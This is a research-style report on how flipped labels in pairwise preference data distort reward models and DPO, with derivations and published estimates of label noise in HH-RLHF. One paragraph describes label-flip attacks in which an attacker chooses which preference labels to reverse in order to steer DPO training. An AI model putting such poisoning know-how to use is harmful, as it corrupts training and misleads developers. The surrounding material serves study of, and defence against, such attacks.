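# Noisy-label learning theory applied to pairwise preference data

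## Preference comparisons as a classification problem with noisy labels

Preference learning fits a model to comparisons instead of scores. Developers of large language models use it once a model can already write fluent text. They show an annotator, who may be a person or another model, a prompt and two candidate responses, record which response the annotator picks, and adjust the model so that responses of that kind become more likely. The two standard methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. In both methods, each comparison is an example with one of two labels, and some of the labels are wrong. Computer scientists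 have studied learning from incorrect binary labels since the 1980s, and much of what they proved also applies to preference data.

HH-RLHF is a public dataset in which crowd workers hired by Anthropic compared pairs of responses, some for helpfulness and some for harmfulness. In one comparison, a user who has been asking for date ideas says that board games are a great one and asks whether there are others. One response enthuses about board games and offers to design a custom game. The other suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. The dataset labels the first response as preferred. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, cite this pair as a clear labeling mistake.

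### The reward model as a classifier

The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward r and sets the probability that response a beats response b at

p = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function.

Equal rewards give p = 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

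Fitting r is then a classification problem. The input is an ordered pair (a, b), the label is +1 if a wins and −1 if b wins, and the classifier's score is r(a) − r(b). *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that swapping the two responses reverses both the label and the sign of the score, a property that ordinary classification lacks.

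The margin z combines the label and the scores in one number, the model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the recorded loser. It is positive when the model scores the recorded winner higher. The logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) equals −log σ(z), the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded outcome. The loss is about 0.13 at a margin of 2 and about 2.13 at a margin of −2. Minimizing the total loss over a dataset is maximum-likelihood estimation of r.

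### DPO and the implicit reward

RLHF's second stage trains the language model to earn reward without moving too far from where it started. Write π for a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt, and π_ref for the reference policy, the model before preference training. The objective is

J(π) = (average of r(a) when a comes from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) under π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and β scales the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

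This problem has an exact solution. Let π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Put that in place of r in the objective and the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π*. So the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). For example, if the reference policy gives two responses probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0 and 1, the probability of the better response rises from 0.4 to about 0.64 with β = 1, to only 0.42 with β = 10, and to nearly 1 with β = 0.1.

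Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 by inverting the formula for the optimal policy, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) repeats the derivation. The optimal policy determines the reward up to the constant β log Z, so any policy π can be treated as optimal for an implicit reward, β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). The constant is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and the margin is the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. DPO trains π directly by applying the logistic loss to this margin. Results on how flipped labels affect the logistic loss therefore bear on both reward models and DPO.

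### Flips and the three classical noise models

The clean label is the preference the annotator would have reported without error, and the observed label is the one in the dataset. A flip occurs when the two differ, and the flip rate ε is the probability of a flip, assumed to be below 1/2. If response a has a clean win probability of p, it is recorded as the winner either when it won and no flip occurred, with probability (1 − ε)p, or when it lost and a flip occurred, with probability ε(1 − p). The observed win probability is the sum, q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With ε = 0.2, a response that wins 90% of clean comparisons wins 74% of recorded ones.

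*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) sets out three noise models that differ in what the flip probability depends on. Under symmetric noise, the flip probability is the same for every pair. An annotator who hits the wrong button once in twenty pairs, whatever the pairs are about, produces symmetric noise.

Under class-conditional noise, the probability that a label is flipped depends on the clean label. In a pairwise comparison, the clean label records whether the first or second response is better. Suppose a dataset always lists GPT-4's response first and GPT-3.5's second, and the annotator leans towards GPT-4 regardless of quality. GPT-4's wins are labeled correctly, while some of GPT-3.5's wins are reversed. Nishimori and colleagues use the extreme case, where every GPT-3.5 win is reversed. That case violates their condition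 that both flip rates stay below one half, but a 30% reversal rate would satisfy it.

Under instance-dependent noise, the flip probability depends on the pair's content. For example, an annotator may make mistakes often when comparing two proofs but rarely when comparing two recipes. Menon and colleagues think human annotation behaves roughly like this, with more noise on intrinsically harder cases. A later section covers flips that concentrate on close pairs.

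### Three things that go by the name of noise

Papers on preference data use "noise" for at least three phenomena, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

One source of label noise is randomness in a sincere choice. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, print a pair from HH-RLHF in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Annotators will split on this pair, and neither side is mistaken. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p of preferring one response is close to 1/2, and the label correctly records something like a coin toss. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define this kind of noise separately from labeling errors.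 In their "uncertain" data, the probability of choosing a over b is σ((r(a) − r(b))/ω), so a larger ω moves every choice closer to 50/50. In their "mislabeled" data, clean labels are reversed with probability ε. The distinction disappears in training. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, observe that DPO typically treats a pair that split the annotators exactly as it treats a unanimous one.

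The second is a mistaken record, where the annotator preferred a and the dataset has b. The theory in this report mainly concerns this case. The board-game pair is a less clear example of it than it looks, because the user's "others" might mean other activities or other board games, and the crowd worker's choice is easier to defend if it means board games. Researchers cannot observe the clean label, so they infer it.

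The third is systematic bias in the evaluator. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, learned reward models often put more weight on length, or on agreement with the user, than on factual correctness, largely because of unreliable annotators. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a labeler who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Suppose each response gets a bonus c(a) for such a feature. The recorded preferences then follow σ((r(a) + c(a)) − (r(b) + c(b))), which is a valid Bradley–Terry model with the wrong reward. No amount of further data from the same annotators would expose the error. One can describe the bias as instance-dependent noise, but where the bonus outweighs a real difference in quality, the flip probability exceeds 1/2 and the theorems no longer apply. The GPT-4 example is a borderline case, with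 a bias mild enough to count as flips.

### What minimizing a loss can recover

The risk of a scoring rule is its average loss over the whole population of comparisons, not just the pairs in the dataset. The goal is to minimize the risk under the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrongly ordered pair and 0 otherwise. This loss is hard to optimize because it is flat almost everywhere, so practitioners minimize a smoother substitute. It therefore matters what can be learned from the substitute's minimizer.

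For a pair (a, b), let s = r(a) − r(b) and let p be the probability that a wins. The average loss is p·ℓ(s) + (1 − p)·ℓ(−s). For the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to s is σ(s) − p, so the minimum is at σ(s) = p. The minimizing score therefore determines p, which makes the logistic loss a probability-estimating loss.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), instead has its minimum at s = 1 whenever p is above 1/2 and at s = −1 whenever p is below, so a response that wins 51% of the time gets the same score as one that wins 99% of the time. The sign of the score shows which response is preferred more often, but its size doesn't show how much more often. A loss whose minimizer always gets the sign right is classification-calibrated, which Nishimori and colleagues describe as the minimal requirement for a loss in binary classification. The logistic loss is also classification-calibrated,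 because its minimizer determines p and therefore which side of 1/2 p is on. Im and Li list two preference methods, DPO and SLiC, as the logistic and hinge cases of a general family.

Classification calibration assumes that the score for each pair can take any value, whereas a reward model's scores have to be differences of rewards. Take three responses where a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 55% and a beats c 65%, with all three pairs equally common. A score of 1 minimizes the hinge loss on each pair separately, but differences add up, so scores of 1 for a over b and b over c would give a score of 2 for a over c. Minimizing the average loss over all three pairs gives r(a) − r(b) = 1 and r(b) = r(c), which loses the preference for b over c even though no labels were flipped. The logistic loss avoids this problem under the Bradley–Terry model, because the scores that minimize it on each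 pair are the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first response wins, and the model makes these log-odds differences of rewards.

### From 1988 to preference data

Menon and colleagues trace the study of symmetric label noise to Angluin and Laird in 1988. For the next two decades, results typically covered a particular family of classifiers and often assumed that the clean classes were linearly separable. In 2008 Long and Servedio showed that, with linear scorers, even symmetric noise can cause training with a broad class of convex losses to produce classifiers hardly better than guessing. In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct any loss for noise when the class-conditional flip rates are known. In 2015 Ghosh and colleagues showed that losses whose values for the two labels sum to a constant are robust to symmetric noise without any correction, and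 Menon and colleagues extended parts of this result to noise that varies with the instance.

In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues, including Natarajan, who led the 2013 work, applied the correction to preference learning with DPO. Nishimori and colleagues did the same with the constant-sum losses in 2025. Wang and colleagues, however, tried traditional noise-learning methods on preference data and judged them poorly suited, because such methods typically assume that the noise does not depend on the instance.

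### Published estimates of wrong labels

Im and Li repeat the circulating claim that more than 25% of HH-RLHF is noise. They cite Wang and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues, but neither source counted wrong labels.

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the training order each time, and averaged the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models contradicted labels they had trained on. The group then had GPT-4 relabel the validation set and sorted the pairs by this average. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those with averages near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Most labels in the lowest group are probably reversed, unless GPT-4 and the reward models share a bias. But the 25% also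 includes pairs just below zero, where GPT-4's agreement with the original label is close to chance.

Yeh and colleagues counted how many of eight outside reward models, taken from the top of a public leaderboard, agreed with each label. No model agreed with the label for 7.11% of pairs, and agreement was low for a further 18.66%, making 25.8% in total. Three people then re-annotated a small sample. Of the clear human mistakes they found, 64% were in the group where no model agreed with the label. Where the three disagreed, the causes were mostly differing thresholds (37%), differing criteria (29%) and subjective questions (28%), none of which is a flip in the sense used here. I think the 7% is the better guide to mistaken records in HH-RLHF, but it is rough, since some mistakes fall outside that group and some labels inside it may be right. Both studies' totals are near a quarter, but this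 is weak corroboration because each depends on the chosen cut-off.

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 relabel HH-RLHF four times. They classed a pair as reliable, and upheld or reversed its original label, when at least three of the four verdicts agreed, and as vague when the verdicts split two against two. Three further categories covered toxic chosen responses, identical responses and empty responses, which reversing the label would not fix. Their results also give reason for caution about using reward models as judges, because the accuracy of ready-made reward models on the cleaned mixed test set ranged from 46% to 80%, where guessing gives 50%.

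Older evidence comes from how often people agree with one another. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labelers agreed with researchers on 73% of comparisons (±3 points), and that researchers agreed with one another on 65% of the hardest comparisons and up to 95% of those they had discussed. These rates do not determine a flip rate, because people can disagree without either making an error. If every pair had a definite better response and both parties erred independently at rate ε, they would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², and 63% agreement would imply ε of about 0.25. But two people who never err would also agree 63% of the time if, on each pair, each independently had a 75.5% chance of preferring the more popular response.

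A more telling test is to reverse the suspect labels and see whether training improves. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) used a committee of six reward models to flag pairs in four preference datasets where the models disagreed with the label, ran DPO after removing or flipping those pairs, and scored the resulting models' responses with another reward model. When a majority vote was enough to flag a pair, removal beat flipping on all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removal raised the average score from 6.32 to 8.48, while flipping lowered it to 3.18. Flipping should have helped if most of the flagged labels had been reversed. On HH-RLHF, when all six models had to disagree with the label, flipping scored 6.84, removal 6.28 and the untouched data 6.00. This fits the finding of Yeh and colleagues that outright mistakes are concentrated among pairs where every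 model disagrees with the label.

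## How flipped labels distort the logistic loss and DPO

Because the logistic loss is probability-estimating, a model trained on flipped labels learns the observed win probability q instead of the clean one p. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

Symmetric flips therefore shrink every win probability's distance from 1/2 by the same factor. The factor is positive because ε is below 1/2, so q is above 1/2 exactly when p is. With unlimited data, a model that could score each pair freely would still pick the right winner every time. But reward models and DPO do not score pairs freely, so changing the size of their scores can also change the order.

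### Compressed reward gaps

The reward gap that minimizes the logistic loss on a pair is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Suppose a response wins 80% of clean comparisons and ε is 0.2. Then q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the fitted gap is log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, where clean labels would have given log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The compression is stronger for larger gaps:

| Clean win probability p | Clean gap | Observed win probability q at ε = 0.2 | Fitted gap |
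|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.794 | 1.35 |
| 1.00 | unbounded | 0.80 | 1.39 |

When labels flip with probability ε, a response that wins every clean comparison is labeled the winner with probability q = 1 − ε, so the fitted gap on a single pair cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). This limit is 1.39 at ε = 0.2 and 2.94 at ε = 0.05.

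Near zero, the curve from clean to fitted gap has slope 1 − 2ε, so flips act like a larger β for close pairs. DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by exp(gap/β), so multiplying the gap by 1 − 2ε has the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2, this makes β 1.67 times as large. Lowering β could undo the effect for close pairs, but no single β works for all pairs, because wide gaps shrink proportionally more than narrow ones.

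### Flipped Bradley–Terry data no longer follow a Bradley–Terry model

In a Bradley–Terry model, reward gaps add up. Take responses a, b and c with rewards 0, 2 and 4, and flip 10% of labels. The clean win probability across a gap of 2 is 0.881, which becomes 0.805 after flips, with log-odds of 1.42. Across the outer gap of 4, the clean probability of 0.982 becomes 0.886, with log-odds of 2.05. If gaps still added up, the outer one would be 2 × 1.42 = 2.83. No assignment of rewards reproduces all three observed probabilities. (A later section uses this mismatch to estimate ε.)

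If the three pairs are equally common, minimizing the logistic loss gives adjacent gaps of 1.21 and an outer gap of 2.43. The fitted model understates how often the better response wins in the adjacent pairs and overstates it in the outer pair, but it keeps the order a, b, c.

Flipped labels can also make the model rank responses in the wrong order. Add a response d with reward 4.5, and suppose annotators compare only a with b, b with c, and a with d. These comparisons form no loop, so the model can match every observed log-odds exactly. It places b, c and d at 1.42, 2.83 and 2.10 above a. The value for d is too low because the log-odds for a gap of 4.5 are close to the ceiling, while those for each gap of 2 are well below it. The fitted model therefore ranks c above d, although d has the higher reward. More data of the same kind would not correct the ranking, and neither would a small share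 of direct comparisons between c and d.

### A flip adds the margin to the loss

The effect of a single flip follows from an identity. Since 1 + exp(z) = exp(z) · (1 + exp(−z)),

ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) = log[(1 + exp(−z))/(1 + exp(z))] = −z.

Reversing a label changes the margin from z to −z, so the loss on the reversed label is ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. If z is the margin under the clean label, the average loss over flips is

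(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz.

On average, the logistic loss on flipped labels equals the loss on clean labels plus a penalty of ε times the margin z. With z = 4 and ε = 0.2, the clean loss is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.8. For a pair whose clean label is certain, the total is smallest at z = log((1 − ε)/ε), the same ceiling as before. A later section derives a correction that subtracts this penalty.

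The identity is simpler for log-linear policies, where π(a) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(a)) for a fixed feature vector ψ(a) and trainable parameters θ. Let v be the winner's feature vector minus the loser's, and let b be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under π_ref. The normalizing constants cancel, so the margin is z = β(θ·v − b), and the gradient of the loss on the pair is −βσ(−z)v. Flipping the label changes the sign of both v and z, so the gradient becomes +βσ(z)v. Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the value of θ. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give this as a lemma and credit it to an earlier paper on attacks. An attacker who can choose which labels to reverse can therefore calculate how much each flip changes the gradient before training starts. A later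 section covers defences against this.

The shift is constant, but its size relative to the correct gradient grows with the margin. At the start of DPO, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero, and a correct and a flipped label push θ in opposite directions, each with magnitude β/2 times that of v. At a margin of 3, these factors are 0.05β for a correct label and 0.95β for a flipped one. Averaged over flips, the push in the right direction is proportional to σ(−z) − ε, which starts at 1/2 − ε, reaches zero at the ceiling, and turns negative beyond it.

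### One vector carries all the labels

The identity also separates the labels from the rest of the loss. Any function is the sum of a part that is unchanged when z changes sign and a part that reverses, and for the logistic loss the second part is a straight line:

ℓ(z) = ½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)] − z/2.

The bracket has the same value whichever response the dataset records as the winner. Averaged over the dataset, the second term is −(β/2) θ·m plus a constant, where m is the average of v over all pairs, so labels affect log-linear DPO only through m. Each flip reverses the sign of one v, so symmetric flips on average shrink m to (1 − 2ε)m without changing its direction.

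Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) prove the general version for classification with linear scorers in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*. If ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) is linear in z, the average loss splits into a term that doesn't depend on the labels and a term that depends on them only through the average of label times feature vector, which they call the mean operator. In preference data, the label times the feature difference is v, so their mean operator is m. The logistic and squared losses meet this condition, so the result covers DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with the loss (z − 1/2)². The standard hinge loss does not, so the result does not cover SLiC.

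Flips shorten m without changing its direction, but for the logistic loss they generally change the direction of the minimizer, which balances m against the label-free term. The squared loss is an exception because its label-free term is quadratic. If the reference policy is also log-linear, with parameters θ_ref, flips multiply the optimal θ − θ_ref by exactly 1 − 2ε. IPO then orders the implicit rewards as it would on clean labels, though that order may itself be wrong.

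For the losses that qualify, Patrini and colleagues show that if the length of θ is at most B, the clean minimizer's average loss on noisy labels exceeds the noisy minimizer's by at most a constant times the product of B, the larger of the two flip rates, and the length of m. They also injected flips into eight small classification datasets and trained linear classifiers with the logistic loss. Flipping 20% of the labels in each class changed the uncorrected classifier's test error by between −1 and +7 percentage points. The error rose from 13% to 14% on a dataset of Australian credit applications and from 27% to 34% on one of sonar readings. These were ordinary classification tasks rather than preference data, but the results suggest that linear models often tolerate moderate symmetric noise.

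### Long and Servedio's counterexample

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010), the full version of a result announced in 2008, shows that randomly flipped labels can make minimizing any convex potential produce an inaccurate classifier. A convex potential is a loss that is convex, never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and tends to zero for large margins. The logistic loss satisfies all of these conditions. For any such loss and any flip rate strictly between 0 and 1/2, Long and Servedio construct four examples that a linear scorer can classify perfectly, but the linear scorer that minimizes the loss under flips gets two of them wrong.

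All the labels in their construction are positive, so the examples can be read as winner-minus-loser vectors. For example, the construction works for the logistic loss at ε = 0.1 with one pair at v = (1, 0), two pairs at v = (0.02, −0.02) and one pair at v = (0.02, 0.10). A scorer that uses only the first feature orders all four correctly. On clean labels, raising that feature's weight to 100 gives margins of 100 on the first pair and 2 on the others. With 10% flips, a margin of 100 on the first pair gives that pair an average loss of about 10, so the weight has to stay near the ceiling of 2.2. The other three pairs then have margins of about 0.04, which give predicted probabilities close to 50%. Raising the second feature's weight increases the last pair's margin five times as much as it reduces the margin of each middle pair. Minimizing the noisy loss gives weights of about (2.45, 9.27)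 and margins of 2.45, −0.14, −0.14 and 0.98, so the scorer ranks the two middle pairs incorrectly.

The theorem also applies to log-linear DPO with a log-linear reference policy, because its margin is then β(θ − θ_ref)·v, a linear classifier's score on v. Log-linear DPO trained to convergence can therefore order pairs incorrectly under symmetric flips on some datasets, even with unlimited data. The errors in the resulting policy can also be large. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of −0.14 turns an even split in the reference policy into roughly 80/20 in favor of the worse response.

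The result applies less widely than its title suggests. Long and Servedio choose the data to fit the loss and the flip rate, and the theorem does not establish how common such data are. Even on data of this type, the failure can be partial. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) describes a 21-feature version, where the sign of the sum of the features classifies every example correctly. With 800 training examples and 10% flips, it reports a test error of 26.61% for LogitBoost, which minimizes the logistic loss one feature at a time. That is much better than random guessing, but the best method tested, a booster with a non-convex loss, has an error of 9.82%.

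The argument also depends on linear scorers, which force a choice between a few errors with large loss and many with small loss. A model free to score each pair separately could assign low confidence everywhere and keep every sign right. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the model class rather than to the loss or the algorithm. A neural language model is far more flexible than a log-linear policy, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Flexible features do not fully remove the problem, though. Even a reward model with a separate free parameter for every response has to express each score as a difference of rewards, and the example with response d shows that this constraint alone can reverse an order.

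The theorem also concerns the minimizer, and training may stop long before reaching it. In the four-pair example, m is proportional to (1.06, 0.06), which orders every pair correctly. A short run of gradient descent from the reference policy moves θ roughly along m and would get all four right, with or without flips. (Long and Servedio do prove that early stopping fails to help, but for boosting algorithms that fully optimize one feature's weight in each round.)

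Short training can misorder pairs even when no labels are flipped. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) studies the loss 1 − z, whose minimizer among linear scorers of bounded length points along m. In one of the paper's examples, a quarter of the data has v = (1, 0), a quarter has v ≈ (0.05, 1) and half has v = (0.05, −0.10). With clean labels, m is about (0.29, 0.20), which misorders the last half, although a linear scorer could order everything correctly. Following m protects against symmetric flips, but it keeps any ordering errors that m makes on clean labels.

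### Im and Li's theorem for short training

Im and Li prove that under suitable conditions m is good enough. In their setup, every prompt has the same two answers, each one token long. The prompt's embedding, the vector from which the model's last layer computes the answer, belongs to one of two clusters on a sphere, and the cluster determines which answer is better. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a bell curve, with tightness γ. The angle between the cluster centers is 2φ. Training changes only the last layer, by gradient descent in infinitely small steps, and stops early. The theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC.

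In the proof, all margins are zero at the start of training, so all comparisons have equal weight and the first update follows the average of the labeled embeddings. Flips shrink this average by a factor of 1 − 2ε, but with enough comparisons it still points nearly along the line between the two cluster centers. Because training is short, the decision boundary rotates only slightly after the first update, and if the clusters are tight, few embeddings lie near it.

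With N comparisons, the tolerated flip rate is

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N),

where C depends on the angle between the clusters and the length of training. With probability of at least about 1 − 4/N, the share of new comparisons that the model orders wrongly is then at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the embedding dimension. For d = 4096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent is about −6 at γ = 1/8 and −273 at γ = 1. The required sample grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors, because flips shorten the average vector while its random error stays about the same size. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the required sample by nine.

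Im and Li also prove that the expected error is 1/2 at ε = 1/2 and has an inflection point there. Reversing every label in a dataset reverses every prediction, so the expected errors at ε and 1 − ε sum to one. The error therefore rises almost linearly with ε when ε is close to 1/2.

The constants in the formal theorem make it inapplicable to any realistic dataset. It requires cos φ to be below γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always less than 1/5, so the cluster centers must be at least 157° apart. It also requires tan φ to be at most √(log N), and together the two conditions imply N > e²⁴, or more than 26 billion comparisons. Without the second condition, the theorem would still require over 10 million. It is better used to identify which quantities matter than to guarantee the result of a particular training run.

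Im and Li tested the predictions on simulated clusters and then by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. For the language model, they used Anthropic's model-written evaluations, whose statements either match or contradict a given behavior, and flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained for two epochs with β = 0.1 and averaged 10 runs for each setting. They measured separation as the distance between the average embeddings of matching and contradicting statements. This distance was 5.09 for "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18.26 for "willingness to make acausal trades", meaning deals between agents who cannot communicate.

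With all three losses, test accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the better-separated behavior and began a roughly linear decline sooner on the other. Im and Li report the accuracies as curves, so the results agree with the theory in the shape of those curves. The experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions. The embeddings have an average length of 139.6, and if the separations are on the same scale, even the better-separated clusters are only about 8° apart.

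Separation also varied with the model. It was 3.33 and 10.31 on the two behaviors for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and 7.21 and 19.46 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction-tuned model was the most robust to flips on both behaviors and the 3B model the least, although the gains in robustness were marginal beyond a certain separation. Three models and two behaviors are a small sample, and the models differ in size and prior training, which could affect robustness in other ways. The task is also closer to classifying statements than to comparing two long answers, where the winner-minus-loser vectors vary much more from pair to pair.

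## Why position-dependent flips can reduce to a single flip rate

The calculations so far used one flip rate for every comparison, but real annotators' error rates may depend on the order of the responses. The clean winner is the response an annotator would have picked without error. Someone who gets tired of reading and clicks on the first response makes a mistake only when the clean winner comes second. This is class-conditional noise, where the class is the clean winner's slot. Let ε₁ be the flip probability when the clean winner is in slot one, and ε₂ when it is in slot two.

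Unequal rates do real damage in ordinary classification. If the response in slot one wins clean comparisons with probability p, the dataset records it as the winner with probability

ε₂ + (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)p.

An annotator might never err when the better response comes first but err 20% of the time when it comes second. If the first response is better with probability p, this annotator picks it with probability 0.2 + 0.8p, which is above 1/2 whenever p is above 0.375. For p between 0.375 and 0.5, the more frequent label in the dataset is therefore wrong. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) cites the standard result that such noise changes the best classifier only in its threshold. The developers of a spam filter with the same error rates could correct for the noise by raising the threshold on the observed probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but they would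 need to know both rates to calculate the new threshold.

A reward model scores a pair by the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the score changes sign when the responses swap places. The model therefore has no threshold to move, and if the order of the responses is random, separate flip rates for the two positions are unnecessary.

### Swapping the responses

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes preference data as having no distinct positive and negative class, because the pair (a, b) with one label is the same example as (b, a) with the other. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) state in *ROPO* that symmetric and class-conditional noise are equivalent for such data, since swapping the responses changes the true label. Nishimori and colleagues (2025) stated this equivalence as a lemma and proved it in an appendix.

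The proof starts from a single comparison. Let g(a, b) be any score with g(a, b) = −g(b, a), and let the observed label y be +1 if the dataset has slot one as the winner and −1 otherwise. The loss depends only on the margin, y·g(a, b). Swapping the responses replaces y with −y and g(a, b) with g(b, a), and the two sign changes cancel:

(−y)·g(b, a) = y·g(a, b).

One can therefore swap any set of comparisons without changing the risk of any such score.

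Now toss a fair coin for each ordered pair and swap the responses on heads, reversing the clean label along with the observed one. A flipped label stays flipped and a correct one stays correct. Let π₁ be the share of comparisons whose clean winner started in slot one. After the swaps, the clean winner is in slot one half the time. Of those comparisons, a share π₁ were there from the start and have flip rate ε₁, while the others came over from slot two and have flip rate ε₂. Together their flip rate is

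ε̄ = π₁ε₁ + (1 − π₁)ε₂.

After the swaps, comparisons whose clean winner is in slot two are the same mixture as those whose clean winner is in slot one, so both classes flip at the average rate ε̄. The swaps left the risk unchanged, so Nishimori and colleagues conclude that the risk under class-conditional noise equals the risk under symmetric noise at rate ε̄. Their training method, SymPO, has guarantees for symmetric noise, and this lemma is meant to extend them to annotators who err more in one slot.

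When the order is random, the flips made by the annotator from the spam-filter comparison average out to symmetric flips at a rate of 0.1. Suppose a beats b in 40% of clean comparisons. The dataset records a as the winner 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of the time when a is in slot one, which wrongly favors a, and 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time when a is in slot two. The average is 42%, which correctly favors b. Symmetric flips at a rate of 0.1 give the same result, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. The two match for every clean win rate p, because the average of 0.2 + 0.8p and 0.8p is 0.1 + 0.8p.

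Random order also loosens the requirement on the rates. Nishimori and colleagues assume that ε₁ and ε₂ are both below 1/2. With random order, the recorded win probability is ε̄ + (1 − 2ε̄)p, so only the average rate ε̄ has to be below 1/2. For example, an annotator who errs 10% of the time when the better response comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second has an average rate of 0.4, so the data are very noisy but still usable.

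This argument doesn't apply to labels that stay the same when the two items are swapped. *RoLNiP* (2023), for example, deals with pairs labeled "similar" or "dissimilar" according to whether the two items belong to the same class, so the two flip rates stay distinct. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the loss on dissimilar pairs by a constant that depends on both rates and on how common each kind of pair is.

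### The condition missing from the proof

Symmetric noise requires the same flip rate for every pair, but the proof establishes only that the two clean labels have equal flip rates when averaged over their comparisons. Whether each pair also has that rate depends on how the responses were assigned to positions.

To see this, sort the comparisons by content. For a clean winner w and a clean loser l, let λ(w, l) be the probability that w was in slot one. The flip rate for this pair is

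ε(w, l) = λ(w, l)·ε₁ + (1 − λ(w, l))·ε₂.

If ε₁ and ε₂ differ, the flip rate is the same for all pairs only if λ is also the same for all pairs. This means the slot must carry no information about the content once the winner and loser are known.

The condition is stricter if annotators can sincerely prefer either response. Both "a beat b" and "b beat a" then occur among the clean labels, and λ(a, b) and λ(b, a) add up to one, so a constant λ has to be 1/2, meaning that each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. If one answer is certainly right, λ can be a different constant. For example, if the right answer comes second 70% of the time for every question, the single flip rate is 0.3ε₁ + 0.7ε₂.

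The condition fails when slot one always holds the same model's output. Suppose slot one holds model A's answers, slot two holds model B's, and the annotator errs 20% of the time when the better response comes second and never when it comes first. The flip rate is then 0 when A wrote the better answer and 0.2 when B did, so the noise is instance-dependent.

Suppose also that the models are equally good, so that each wins half of the clean comparisons. The dataset then records A as the winner 60% of the time, whereas symmetric flips at the lemma's average rate of 0.1 would preserve the even split. Minimizing the logistic loss gives A's answers a spurious lead of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. DPO trained to its minimum with β = 0.1 multiplies their odds by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, so a policy that was split evenly between two answers before training would choose A's 98% of the time afterward.

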